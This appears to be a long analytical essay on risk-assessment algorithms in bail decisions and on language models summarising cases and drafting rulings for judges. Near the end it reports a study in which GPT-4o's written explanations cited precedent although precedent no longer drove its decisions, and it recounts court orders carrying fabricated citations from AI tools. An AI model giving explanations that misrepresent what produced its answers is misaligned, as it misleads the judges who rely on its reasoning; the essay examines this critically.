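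| PSA recommendation | More needless cash bail; no clear difference in releases followed by an arrest |
| Llama 3, a language model | More needless cash bail and more mistakes overall |
| A signature bond for everyone | No needless cash bail; more releases followed by an arrest among men and non-white people |

The calculation for the PSA depends on the cases in which it disagreed with the commissioner. In the group without the printout, he gave signature bonds to 195 people for whom the PSA recommended cash bail. Their behaviour was recorded, so we can count how often the PSA would have been wrong. He also required cash bail from 89 people for whom the PSA recommended a signature bond, and nobody knows how they would have behaved on one. If all 89 would have had a new arrest, the commissioner was right every time and the PSA was wrong. If none would have, the reverse is true. Between these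 two extremes, the difference between the PSA's number of mistakes and the commissioner's changes by 178, or 19 percentage points.

The comparison therefore produces a range instead of a single number. Data from the other group narrow it to roughly 14 points at most, because the commissioner departed from fewer signature bond recommendations when given the printout. Without a second group, such ranges can be too wide to use. When Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to sentencing records from Pennsylvania, where the judges had never seen the algorithm's predictions and disagreed with them more often, they could not tell whether the judges or the algorithm did better.

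In Dane County the range was narrow enough to show that the PSA was harsher than the commissioner. In the cases without a printout, it recommended cash bail in 36 per cent and he required it in 25 per cent. His decisions were clearly better than the PSA's recommendations if needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new arrest. Below that ratio, including when the two mistakes are equally bad, the result for all arrestees is ambiguous. An earlier version of the paper, a preprint of October 2024, gives a similar ratio for missed hearings (1.63) and a much lower one for violent arrests (0.35). The PSA was never clearly better than the commissioner, even when Ben-Michael and colleagues treated a release followed by an arrest as 100 times worse than needless cash bail.

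The language model was Llama 3, which Meta released in April 2024. It received the same facts as the PSA and was told to act as a Dane County judge and require cash bail if the risks were "too high". It had neither the police statement nor the lawyers' arguments, and it had to give its decision before its explanation. The prompt did not define "too high", so the result may reflect the model's default strictness as much as its ability to predict. Llama 3 is also far weaker than the models of late 2026. The experiment demonstrates well how to test a model on old cases without giving it any power over defendants, but it gives little evidence of how a current model would do.

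Giving everyone a signature bond does better than the commissioner if needless cash bail is roughly twice as bad as a release followed by an arrest. A county that weighs the two errors this way has a stronger case for giving up cash bail than for providing scores.

### The first analysis and its finding about women

Imai and colleagues' first analysis, which they began circulating in 2020, was more ambitious. They divided defendants into those who would offend only if released on easy terms, those who would offend whatever the judge decided, and those who would not offend in either case. Ideally, a judge would be strict only with the first group. But nobody can observe how one person behaves under two different decisions, so the method needs stronger assumptions, in particular that the researchers have recorded everything that affects both the judge's decision and the defendant's conduct.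 They had no record of what the lawyers said in court, so they also tested how much the results would change if this assumption failed.

Like the later paper, the first analysis found little overall effect. It found no substantial effect on racial differences, but it did find suggestive evidence that the PSA made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores, which would widen an existing gap between the sexes. In the raw counts, the share of women who received a signature bond rose from 79 to 84 per cent, while the share of men fell from 74 to 72. The data included only 400 women, and a gap of 5 points between two groups of 200 can easily arise by chance. The finding therefore justifies little more than another look in a larger sample.

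The later method avoids the strong assumption because it depends only on what each person would have done on a signature bond. Its drawback is that it counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would have been arrested again on a signature bond, even if that person would also have been arrested again on cash bail.

### Whether the printout worked only through the commissioner

The cancelling argument requires that the printout affect defendants only by changing the commissioner's choice of bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues treat this as guaranteed by the trial's design. The account of the hearings by Greiner and colleagues gives two reasons to doubt this.

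First, the defendants heard about the scores. The commissioner usually mentioned the PSA when he announced his decision, and if he forgot, the assessor often brought it up. Someone who has just learned that a court considers them likely to miss a hearing might behave differently.

Second, the county's pretrial services office used the printout. The commissioner rarely specified a level of supervision. When he didn't, the office set it from the DMF for people in the printout group and used its own judgement for everyone else. Two people with the same bond could therefore receive different supervision depending on whether their case number was odd or even.

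Even a small effect of this kind would distort the result. Suppose that closer supervision prevented a new arrest for two people in every 100, all on signature bonds, and that the commissioner made the same decisions he would have made without the printout. Among all cases, the share with a signature bond and a new arrest would fall by two percentage points, and the share with a signature bond and no new arrest would rise by two. The formula would show four fewer mistakes per 100, although his decisions had not changed. If the DMF led to looser supervision, the error could go the other way. Nobody has shown that either effect was large, but the estimate is less secure than readers might expect from a randomised trial.

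The two groups may also have been more alike than the design intended. Hanson told the researchers that as he grew used to the PSA, he became better at guessing parts of it in cases without a printout. If he used those guesses, the PSA influenced some of his decisions in the comparison group too, and the measured effect would be smaller than the true one.

### What the null result shows

The result comes mainly from one commissioner in one county. Hanson already had plenty of other information, including a court database he could search from his desk. He also thought the PSA used most of the factors he already considered important, so he may have learned less from it than a judge with less information or different habits would. He was already lenient by American standards, ordering signature bonds in three quarters of cases.

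The misclassification rate is also a rough measure of mistakes. Cash bail did not necessarily mean jail. In the first analysis's data, 53 of the 238 people who received cash bail in the group without printouts went on to have a new arrest, which suggests that most of those 53 had been released. Some people given a signature bond stayed in jail, for example because immigration authorities had asked the jail to hold them. Needless cash bail can therefore mean paying a few hundred dollars or spending months in jail, and both count equally in the misclassification rate.

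The sample size is another limitation. Ben-Michael and colleagues call their estimates relatively precise, but also describe the results as an illustration of the method on interim data, about 40 per cent of the cases in the trial. By their own calculations, a sample of about this size, 2,000 cases, would detect a true difference of 10 percentage points 82 per cent of the time, but a difference of 5 points only 30 per cent of the time. With 5,000 cases, close to the size of the full trial, the chance of detecting a 5-point difference is still only 62 per cent.

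An improvement as large as 5 points was unlikely because the printout changed so few decisions. If it only ever moved the commissioner towards the recommendation, it changed his decision in 5.6 per cent of cases. If every change had corrected a mistake, the misclassification rate would have fallen by 5.6 points. If two thirds of the changes had been corrections and one third new mistakes, it would have fallen by only 1.9 points. A trial would need more than 50,000 cases to have a good chance of detecting a fall that small.

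The null result is therefore good evidence against a large improvement in this commissioner's decisions, but it is compatible with a small improvement, no effect or slight harm. It also doesn't show how accurate his decisions would have been if he had followed the advice more often, although the comparison with the PSA alone gives little reason to think that following all of it would have helped. The result does show that a judge's confidence in a tool is weak evidence that the tool improves decisions. Hanson called the PSA "the best tool I have", believed that it improved his decisions, and told a researcher he would be "astonished" if it turned out to have had no effect on missed hearings, new arrests or time in jail.

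### The full trial

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, January 2024) summarises the results for all 30 months of cases, with two years of follow-up. It compares outcomes for the two groups. This comparison avoids the selective labels problem because it doesn't require knowing whether any particular decision was right.

The printout again changed decisions modestly. Among people with a new-arrest score of 5, the share who received a signature bond fell from 58 to 45 per cent, while the share who received cash bail of $500 or less rose from 19 to 30 per cent. But 28 per cent of the printout group had a new arrest, compared with 27 per cent of the other group, a difference that chance can easily explain. Missed hearings, violent arrests, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

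Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. One is that the PSA predicted poorly in Dane County, where people with high failure-to-appear scores missed court only a little more often than people with low ones. That comparison includes only people who spent at least a day out of jail, and this skewed sample can make the scores look less informative than they are.

The other explanation is that the type of bond made little difference to how people behaved. By their estimate, only about 5 per cent of those arrested would misbehave under one type of bond but not under a stricter one. If so, even a perfect score could not have prevented many missed hearings or arrests by helping the commissioner choose between bonds. It could still have spared people jail by showing him who didn't need cash bail, so this explanation accounts less well for the unchanged number of days in jail.

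### Larger effects from wider reforms

The Manhattan Bail Project, an experiment from the early 1960s that Ares, Rankin and Sturz described in 1963, had a very different result. Judges received a simple risk tool and defendants received phone reminders. According to Ben-Michael and colleagues, the share of defendants released without bail rose from 14 to 60 per cent, with no statistically significant change in missed hearings. They call the project the first randomised trial in the legal field.

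The contrast with Dane County doesn't show that the older tool was better, because judges in New York were releasing so few people without bail that there was far more room for change. The reminders also make it impossible to attribute the New York results to the tool alone. They could help people come to court however risky the judge thought they were, and they gave judges who knew about them another reason to release someone. In Dane County, text reminders were available to both groups, so the trial measured only what the printout added.

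Studies of more recent reforms also cannot separate the effect of the score from that of the rest of the reform. Ben-Michael and colleagues summarise three that compared courts before and after they adopted the PSA or a similar tool together with other changes. Two found that release without bail rose by 20 and 11 percentage points, with no change in missed hearings or new arrests. The third found that missed hearings fell from 30 to 24 per cent and new arrests from 20 to 15 per cent. Dane County had hoped for these improvements, but to learn how much the tool and the reminders each contributed, a court would have to assign them separately, so that some defendants had only one of the two.

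## When judges override the algorithm

A judge who overrides a recommendation may have information that the algorithm lacks, for example that the defendant missed his last hearing because he was in hospital. Overrides based on such information make decisions more accurate. But the judge may also be reacting to something that carries no information about risk, such as a sullen expression or a shocking case from the day before. These overrides make decisions less accurate, even though the judge can feel just as sure about them.

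The outcome of a single case rarely shows whether an override reflected insight. Suppose a judge releases someone whom the algorithm gives a 40 per cent risk, and that person comes to every hearing and stays out of trouble. Six in ten such people would do the same, so the success is weak evidence of insight. If the judge instead detains a low-scoring defendant, no one can observe what that person would have done if released.

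Judges also override the algorithm because they have a different view of how much risk to accept, which is not a matter of prediction. A judge may agree with the algorithm about who is riskier than whom, but want to release more or fewer people than it recommends.

### Comparing groups of the same size

To separate skill from leniency, researchers compare the people a judge released with the people the algorithm would have released if it had released the same number. Take an invented example in which a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants. The algorithm's group is the 80 with the lowest scores. If "failing" means missing court or being arrested again, 20 of the judge's group fail and 16 of the algorithm's would, so the judge's overrides cost four failures. The two groups might overlap like this:

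| | Defendants | Would fail if released |
|---|---|---|
| Both release | 65 | 11 |
| Only the judge releases | 15 | 9 |
| Only the algorithm releases | 15 | 5 |
| Neither releases | 5 | 3 |

In effect, the judge swapped 15 of the algorithm's choices for 15 others, which raised the number of failures among them from 5 to 9. A judge with good private information would make swaps that reduced failures. A judge who only wanted a different release rate would make no swaps, because they would just move the cutoff on the algorithm's ranking and release the same people the algorithm would at that rate.

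In the table, 28 of the 100 people would fail, so releasing 80 at random would produce about 22 failures. This judge does better than chance but worse than the algorithm.

In a real court, nobody would know the 5 in the third row, because the judge detained those 15 people. This is the selective labels problem again. Researchers would have to estimate the number, and the comparison would only be as good as their estimate.

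### Sixty-two judges in one city

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, made this comparison for a large, unnamed mid-Atlantic city. The detailed figures are in their September 2023 working paper, which has the same main findings as the published version. The data cover 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges between October 2016 and March 2020.

The city had used a risk assessment instrument since the mid-2000s. It built the instrument from the records of its own defendants and updated it several times. Like the PSA, it adds up points to give two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of a missed hearing and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommends detaining anyone who scores 6 for new arrests (16 per cent of cases) and releasing everyone else, usually with regular check-ins.

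The judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing, then announced the decision to the defendant, who appeared by video from the jail. The prosecutor was almost never present. Most of the judges' private information therefore came from the rest of the report, which included a detailed description of the charges, the defendant's address and notes from a pretrial officer. In about 10 per cent of cases the officer noted an aggravating factor, most often a perceived threat to the community.

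The judges overrode 12 per cent of recommendations to release and 54 per cent of recommendations to detain, or 18 per cent overall. These figures are based on whether the defendant actually got out, so someone who stayed in jail because they could not pay bail counts as detained. Some of the overrides of release recommendations may therefore be cases in which the judge expected the defendant to pay.

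To estimate what the detained defendants would have done if released, Angelova and colleagues relied on how cases were assigned to judges. The court ran day and night, and judges rotated through its shifts. Among people arrested at the same time and place, the assignment of judges was close to random, so the judges' caseloads were about equally risky. If a judge released everyone with a score below some cutoff, the researchers could see how often that whole group fails. If no judge released all of them, the researchers could plot each judge's release rate against the failure rate among the people that judge released, draw a line through the points and extend it to 100 per cent. For example, if 12 per cent fail for judges who release 80 per cent of the group, and 13 per cent fail for judges who release 90 per cent, the line reaches 14 per cent at full release. Repeating this for different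 score cutoffs gives the algorithm's failure rate at each judge's own release rate.

Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, overrides raised the failure rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, about 15 per cent of the average rate. Most judges (69 per cent) did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random.

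These judges could see the algorithm's score when they decided. The result therefore compares judges advised by the algorithm with the algorithm alone, and most of the judges did worse.

### How firm the estimates are

The failure rates help explain the finding that most judges did worse than chance. The judges released 83 per cent of defendants, and 15.9 per cent of those released failed, which is about 13.2 failures for every 100 people arrested. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 14.7 would have failed if the judges had released all 100. Releasing the other 17 would therefore have added only 1.5 failures, a rate of about 9 per cent, so the people the judges detained were safer on average than the people they released.

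But the 14.7 per cent is an extrapolation, with a standard error of 1 percentage point. If the true figure were 16.7 per cent, the detained people would have failed about 21 per cent of the time, and the judges as a group would have done better than chance. This makes the 69 per cent uncertain too, with a standard error of 14 percentage points.

The comparison with the algorithm is firmer. The estimate that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm has a standard error of 6 points. It depends less on extending the line, because at the lower score cutoffs there was usually at least one judge who released everyone. When Angelova and colleagues extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and made best- and worst-case assumptions about the remaining defendants, they still found that at least 87 per cent of judges did worse. But this result requires random assignment of cases.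 Without it, assuming only that either all or none of the detained defendants would have failed, the share could be anywhere from 0 to 98 per cent.

The differences between judges were also fairly stable, so luck alone would not explain them. If a judge's estimated failure rate was 1 point above the algorithm's in the first half of their cases, it was, on average, 0.69 points above in the second half.

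### What the better judges did differently

The other 10 per cent of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues and were no more lenient or experienced. Angelova and colleagues also found no significant relationship between doing better and gender, race, political affiliation, a law degree or work as a prosecutor. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges, but this was the only clear result among the eight characteristics tested and could plausibly be due to chance. The estimates for individual judges are too noisy to identify the good ones reliably, so the "better" group in these comparisons includes every judge with a reasonable chance of outperforming the algorithm.

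The better and worse judges used the recorded facts in much the same way. To show this, Angelova and colleagues trained a model for each group to predict its decisions from the facts available to the algorithm. Each model's output is the group's typical decision given those facts, without anything else particular to the case. The two models performed almost identically, and slightly worse than the city's algorithm. The better judges outperformed their model, so whatever they added in individual cases was useful. The worse judges did worse than their model, so they would have improved by being more consistent, even without changing their views about which recorded facts matter.

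Some of the worse judges' mistakes came from how they weighed information in the report. They were less willing than the better judges to release people who had no telephone number or who lived in another state, although neither fact is very informative about risk. They were more willing to release people charged with violence against an adult and people with an aggravating factor, although both the charge and the factor predict failure.

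The worse judges also accounted for the harsher overrides that came after a judge handled the case of a released defendant arrested for a violent crime. Usually a different judge had released that person. In the four shifts after such a case, the judge's release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.4 percentage points, then returned to normal. The drop mainly affected people whom the algorithm recommended releasing. It was 10 points for non-white defendants and less than 1 point for white defendants. The failure rate among released defendants hardly changed, so the extra detentions did not seem to pick out riskier people.

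Of the 28 judges who answered a survey, the better ones reported giving more weight to mental health, substance abuse and the defendant's finances, and less to demographic facts such as race. The survey is small, but its results fit the court records. For defendants with the same risk score, the better judges set money bail less often and were more likely to order supervision, drug or alcohol conditions, or no contact with the victim.

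This last difference could also explain their success. If supervision or treatment prevents failures, a judge who orders it will have a lower failure rate even if they are no better at predicting who is risky. In a comparison at equal release rates, the judge would appear to have chosen the right people to release, when they had actually chosen the right conditions for them. That would still be a valuable skill, and an algorithm limited to "release" or "detain" can't replace it.

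### Accuracy and racial fairness

A judge might accept some loss of accuracy to reduce racial disparities. To test this, Angelova and colleagues compared release rates for white and non-white defendants who would have behaved the same way if released. They took the method from *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022), which attributed two thirds of the gap between white and Black release rates in New York City to the disparate impact of release decisions.

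About a third of the judges in the mid-Atlantic city had a smaller racial gap than the algorithm, and accurate judges were overrepresented among them. The more accurate judges generally reduced the gap without eliminating it, so the less accurate judges can't explain their extra failures as a result of treating people more equally.

### The New York simulation

Angelova and colleagues were following up an influential study of judges in New York City. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a machine learning model on past bail cases and simulated what would have happened if it had made the decisions. The model could have reduced crime by up to 24.7 per cent with the same number of people in jail, or reduced the number in jail by up to 41.9 per cent with no increase in crime. Racial disparities would also have fallen. "Crime" in these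 figures mostly means failing to appear in court, but the simulation showed reductions in every category, including violent crime.

The study also used the near-random assignment of cases to judges. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a stricter one releases 80. Researchers know what happened to all 90, so they can use the algorithm to select the 10 riskiest for detention and compare the remaining 80 with the stricter judge's 80. This avoids guessing how anyone the lenient judge detained would have behaved if released, but it assumes that the two judges had similar defendants and that the lenient judge was about as good as the stricter one at using private information. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges detained, Kleinberg and colleagues had to try different assumptions about how much the judges knew.

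According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the New York judges struggled most with high-risk defendants. They released people with a 75 per cent predicted risk almost as often as people with a 48 per cent risk. Stricter judges drew their extra detentions from the whole range of risk rather than from the next riskiest people. The current charge seemed to distract the judges, who tended to release risky people facing a minor charge and to be too harsh with safe people facing a serious one. As in the later study, a model trained to imitate the judges did better than the judges.

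The simulated gains are an upper estimate of what a court could expect, because in the simulations the algorithm's decisions take effect, whereas a real judge could override them. The mid-Atlantic study measures how much overrides worsen outcomes when judges have had an algorithm for years. It also suggests that the city would gain little from a more advanced tool, since a model of the kind used in New York lowered the failure rate by only 0.4 percentage points more than the city's table of points did.

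### Why Dane County came out differently

In Dane County, the PSA's recommendations did worse than the commissioner did without them, mainly because they would have led to more needless cash bail. This result isn't directly comparable with those of the other two studies, which it seems to contradict. The Dane County analysis evaluated the recommendations as they stood, including the policy rule that made them stricter than the commissioner, whereas the other studies set the algorithm to be exactly as lenient as the judge.

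That difference alone can reverse the result. In the example of the invented judge who released 80 of 100 people, officials might set the same algorithm to release only 60. It would then detain 20 more people, 5 of whom would have failed.

| | Released | Failures | Needless detentions | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 80 | 20 | 12 | 32 |
| Algorithm, as lenient as the judge | 80 | 16 | 8 | 24 |
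| Algorithm, stricter setting | 60 | 11 | 23 | 34 |

The algorithm ranks the defendants better than the judge does, but it makes more mistakes at the stricter setting. In the mid-Atlantic city, unlike in Dane County, the algorithm was about as strict as the judges. It recommended detaining 16 per cent of defendants, and judges detained 17 per cent.

The tools and the courts differed too. The mid-Atlantic city had fitted its tool to data on local defendants, whereas the PSA was built from national data and may have predicted poorly in Dane County. The Dane County commissioner heard from both lawyers before deciding, so he probably had more useful private information than judges who decided from a report.

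The studies also differ in the outcomes they measure and the decisions they compare. The mid-Atlantic study counts a missed hearing or any new arrest as a failure and compares release with detention. The clearest Dane County results concern new arrests and compare two kinds of bond.

Finally, Dane County's result comes mostly from one judge. If one judge in ten is better than a good algorithm, he may be one of them, and the mid-Atlantic results don't rule that out. But we can't conclude from his results that most judges are better.

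### Aims that the score leaves out

All of these comparisons treat a failure as the thing to avoid, but a judge may have other aims. Suppose a woman charged with shoplifting has a high score because of old convictions. If she would receive at most a fine, a judge could reasonably refuse to jail her for two months before trial. Another defendant might lose his job or the care of his children if detained. Overrides for these reasons may be right even if they increase failures.

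The usual reply is that bail law often rules out such aims. In the mid-Atlantic city, the court explicitly told judges that they could consider facts about a defendant only if those facts were relevant to the risk that the defendant would miss court or be arrested again. A judge there who detained someone as a foretaste of punishment would be breaking that rule, even if the judge sincerely believed in punishing defendants this way.

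Angelova and colleagues also checked whether different priorities could explain their results, since judges might care more about violence than about missed hearings. When the researchers weighted each kind of failure by its estimated cost to society, 91 per cent of judges still did worse than the algorithm. Within groups defined by race, age, education or the seriousness of the charge, the share was always at least 74 per cent.

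Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, developed a test that makes weaker assumptions about what judges want, and a UChicago Crime Lab report (2024) explains how it applies to the New York data. The test checks whether a judge's decisions could come from someone who predicts accurately, has some private information and pursues their own aims. If they couldn't, the judge must be making systematic mistakes. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that at least 20 per cent of the New York judges failed this test. The figure is much lower than 90 per cent partly because it is a minimum, which leaves out judges whose own aims might explain their decisions. Using an algorithm only for the decisions in which judges made systematic mistakes improved the results. Whether replacing every decision would help depended on how one weighed failures against detention.

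In a city with such a narrow bail law, the reply seems mostly right. Mercy or proportionality might explain why judges released so many people with high scores, but neither explains why they detained people with low scores because they lacked a telephone or because somebody else had committed a violent crime that week. A wish to avoid blame might explain the detentions that followed somebody else's crime, but the law does not recognise that aim.

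The objection is still right about some individual decisions, because comparing groups of equal size treats every detention as equally harmful. A judge might be able to release only one of two defendants, one with a 20 per cent risk and the other with a 25 per cent risk and sole care of two children. Releasing the parent raises the expected number of failures by 0.05, and the comparison counts this as poor prediction even if the judge estimated both risks perfectly. Checks by race, age, education and charge might not reveal the judge's reason. Angelova and colleagues accept that if judges have such aims, the results show that they fell short of their legal task but do not show that misjudging risk was the only cause.

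The objection is much stronger at sentencing, because the law requires judges to consider punishment and blame as well as risk. Comparing reoffending rates would count the Virginia judges' leniency toward young defendants as an error, even though the law allows it.

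## When the algorithm supplies a draft or a summary

A language model can summarise the case file for a judge, write a research memo on the law, or draft the ruling. These documents look easier to assess than a risk score because they are ordinary legal prose, with reasons the judge can follow and citations the judge can look up.

Drafts and summaries also create two new problems. A summary can leave out a fact without any sign that it is missing. The reasons given in a draft may have had little to do with how the model reached its answer, so a judge can find them persuasive without learning what produced that answer.

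### Checking one draft

*Silicon Formalism* includes a one-paragraph ruling by GPT-5, a model OpenAI released in 2025, on an invented lawsuit. Beatrice Parker suffered severe injuries in Kansas while her friend was driving. Both lived in Nebraska. A court set her damages for pain, suffering and similar harms at $750,000. Kansas capped such damages at $250,000, and Nebraska had no cap. The lawsuit was in South Dakota, and the judge had to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied.

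Suppose a judge received GPT-5's ruling, which chose Nebraska law, as a draft. The quickest check would be to confirm that the cited cases exist. The ruling cites two South Dakota decisions, *Chambers v. Dakotah Charter* and *Selle v. Pierce*, and a legal database would turn up both within a minute or two.

Checking that the cited decisions support the ruling takes longer. In *Chambers*, someone from South Dakota fell from the steps of a bus in Missouri, and the court applied the law of South Dakota, where the bus company was also based. A judge can confirm this by reading a few pages, but deciding whether *Chambers* is similar enough to Parker's case takes legal judgement. The opposing side argued that it wasn't, because the events in the South Dakota decisions were spread across several states, while Parker's accident and injuries all occurred in one.

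GPT-5 also wrote that a Hawaii decision, *Peters*, was distinguishable, without giving a reason. The court in *Peters* relied partly on insurance bought from a local car rental agency, so a judge who read the decision would want to know about the insurance in Parker's case. The draft contains nothing about that insurance.

A judge can find out only by reading the file. One of the human judges in the original experiment, who had a version of the same case, chose Kansas law, citing a car rented in Kansas, the insurance contract, months of treatment in Kansas hospitals and the possibility that the driver had lived in Nebraska more or less by accident. GPT-5's ruling mentions none of this. A longer draft would presumably cover more, and these facts might not change the result, but a judge who read only the draft would have no reason to consider them.

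### How checking uses up the time saved

The next table uses invented figures. Suppose a ruling normally takes a judge 220 minutes: 100 to read the file, 60 to research the law and 60 to write. A language model supplies a draft with eight cited cases and twelve statements of fact.

| What the judge does | Total time | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the draft | 10 min | 210 min |
| Also confirms that the eight cases exist | 18 min | 202 min |
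| Also reads the cited passages | 58 min | 162 min |
| Also traces the twelve facts to the file | 94 min | 126 min |
| Reads the whole file instead of tracing the facts | 158 min | 62 min |
| Also searches for cases that the draft left out | 198 min | 22 min |

The quick checks catch invented cases, the most publicised kind of error. Only the last two steps reveal omissions, and a judge who takes both saves about a tenth of the time.

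Judges will be tempted to stop earlier, and not only out of laziness. If one draft in 50 leaves out a fact that would change the result, a judge who reads every file in full, instead of only tracing the stated facts, needs about 53 extra hours to catch one such omission. In the other 49 cases the full reading changes nothing, so the judge may well conclude that it is unnecessary.

The saving can be real when a task has a fixed list of things to check, as in the default judgment experiment by Worledge and colleagues. Their assistant had to give an answer for every legal requirement, so a missing answer would have been visible. Most rulings have no such list. *Silicon Formalism* also cites an experiment by Schwarcz and colleagues in which AI tools raised law students' productivity by roughly 30 to more than 100 per cent. Those tasks, which included drafting letters and analysing complaints,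 differ from taking responsibility for a ruling that somebody else drafted.

### The algorithm writes and the judge reviews

Boccuzzi, Nico and Manganello, in *Hybridizing Educational Assessment*, describe a two-stage hybrid model of judging. First an algorithm analyses the case data and precedents and drafts a judgment. Then a judge reviews the draft, taking account of context and exceptional circumstances, and keeps authority over the final decision. They propose the same arrangement for marking students' work and offer no data on how it performs in court.

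When an algorithm supplies a draft or a summary, the decision follows an AI-to-human sequence. The judge can still rule either way, but the draft filters the facts and the law. A good argument can therefore be left out before the judge sees it, as a good candidate can when software draws up a shortlist.

A draft ruling also gives the judge more than a recommendation does, because it includes the justification as well as the result. The Dane County framework proposed a type of bond and left the commissioner to work out the reasons. A judge who receives a draft can adopt both the result and the reasons without having formed a view.

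A summary without a proposed result avoids that problem, since the judge still has to decide, but it makes the judge more dependent on the algorithm for the facts. A judge who gets a draft along with the full file has all the facts available but starts with an answer in mind.

A court could also have the judge decide the case first and the model write up the reasons afterward. The decision would be the judge's own, but judges sometimes discover while writing that their reasons do not support their decision. A language model can produce fluent reasons for either side, so a judge who delegates the writing may not notice the problem.

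### Drafting tools in California and China

CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026) describes two pilots of an assistant that the company Learned Hand built using language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The Los Angeles County Superior Court began its pilot in February 2026 under a contract worth about $314,000. Six judges and their research attorneys use the tool mainly to do research, summarise motions and help draft tentative rulings. In Riverside County, which has a $10,000 agreement, seven attorneys use it for research memos but not for rulings. The company tests the tool for accuracy and bias but had not published results when CalMatters reported on the pilots in May.

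So far the work is mostly civil, but the Los Angeles contract also allows the court to use the tool on motions to suppress evidence and on petitions from people already convicted. The county's district attorney, Nathan Hochman, called this his greatest concern. Court officials say they will not extend the tool's use until they have evaluated it, but they would not give CalMatters the detailed criteria.

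When the company's founder asked the Riverside court which tasks caused the most trouble, it suggested that among criminal cases he focus on those with the largest paper records, such as death penalty petitions and parole revocations. This makes sense because summaries save the most time when files are long. But omissions are also hardest to find in long files, and they could do the most harm in a death penalty case.

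There is a dispute over how much courts should tell litigants about their use of AI. Both courts' policies require a judge or attorney to disclose AI use only if AI wrote the entire document. A judge who rewrites one paragraph of a generated ruling apparently doesn't have to disclose that AI was used. Both courts refused to tell CalMatters whether litigants knew about the tests. A spokesperson for the Los Angeles court said it was testing the tool only on motions it had already decided, though the contract permits using it on live cases.

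Courts can reply that judges have always relied on clerks' drafts without saying so. The comparison is fair up to a point, but lawyers who know that a language model helped with an order have a particular reason to check the order's quotations. In the two best-known American failures, the lawyers found the errors.

Chinese courts have gone further in making such tools part of their ordinary work. In December 2022 the Supreme People's Court issued opinions on judicial AI that endorse software that recommends similar past cases to judges and helps generate legal documents. Under the opinions, the output may be used only as a reference, and the judge must make the decision. In 2024 the Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court introduced a system based on a language model. A tool that recommends similar cases has the same weakness as a summary, because the judge doesn't see what it leaves out.

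### The flawed federal orders of 2025

On 30 June 2025 Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, issued an opinion in a securities case. Three weeks later the defendants' lawyers wrote to him about a series of errors in it. Grassley (2025), then chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, listed the errors in a letter asking for an explanation. The opinion attributed statements to the defendants that they said they had never made, quoted decisions that did not contain the quotations, and misstated the outcomes of some cases it cited. Neals (2025) replied that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research. This broke a verbal chambers policy, which he has since put in writing.

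On 20 July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the order named 11 plaintiffs who were never parties to the case. It quoted four phrases that are not in the law and relied on declarations from four people who do not appear in the record. Wingate (2025) explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to synthesise public information from the docket.

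Both judges wrote that their staff had mistakenly posted an early draft before the usual review. If so, the two orders are weak evidence of how well judges catch errors when they review a draft, but they show how easily a draft can miss review. A language model's first version already reads like a finished opinion, which may make that mistake more likely.

The corrected Mississippi order is more revealing because Wingate's chambers issued it knowing that the first version, issued three days earlier, contained serious errors. The new version still cited a Fourth Circuit case that does not exist, although confirming that a case exists is the easiest check of all. The news outlet Mississippi Today questioned the citation that same month.

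On 22 October 2026 the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals cancelled the injunction that Wingate had later granted and ordered the case moved to another judge, citing "extraordinarily grave errors". It imposed no sanction and did not decide whether the law was constitutional. Besides the invented material, the majority found that Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedent.

Wingate now requires a second clerk to review every draft before it reaches him, and his staff attach a printed copy of each cited case. Printing the cases should expose invented ones, since there would be nothing to print. It would not have exposed the 11 extra plaintiffs, because someone has to compare the draft with the docket to find them, and it does not reveal facts or cases that the draft leaves out.

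The federal courts' interim guidance, issued on 31 July 2025, has a similar gap. According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025), it cautions against delegating decisions to AI and recommends that users independently verify everything AI produces and consider whether to disclose its use. Verifying a list of citations is practical, but verifying a summary of a long file would mean reading the file, leaving little reason to have the summary.

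### Language models compared with judges

Judges could check drafts less if the models that wrote them were reliable enough. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on an appeal in a war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The materials varied in whether precedent favoured upholding the conviction and whether the defendant was remorseful or defiant. When precedent favoured upholding a remorseful defendant's conviction, GPT-4o upheld it in all 25 runs, while only 40 per cent of the judges did. Overall, precedent influenced GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy for the defendant did not, which was the reverse of the result for the judges.

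The trial judgments ran to about 164,000 words, more than GPT-4o could process at once, so it first summarized them and the precedents, then decided from the summary. Posner and Saran acknowledge that summarizing may have lost details that matter for the legal analysis, and a reader could not tell from the result whether it did.

They also found good evidence that a model's stated reasons can differ from what drives its answers. In one variation, they told GPT-4o that real judges are influenced by sympathy and that it should take sympathy into account. Sympathy still had no detectable effect on its decisions, but the effect of precedent disappeared. Yet 89 per cent of its explanations referred to precedent. A judge reading one of those explanations would have thought that precedent had decided the case, although the opposite precedent would probably have led to the same result.

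The human judges' explanations had a comparable fault, since none of the judges mentioned the sympathy that seems to have influenced their decisions. Three of the 31 judges gave reasons that supported the opposite of the result they chose. GPT-4o never did that, so its drafts would have passed a check for internal consistency.

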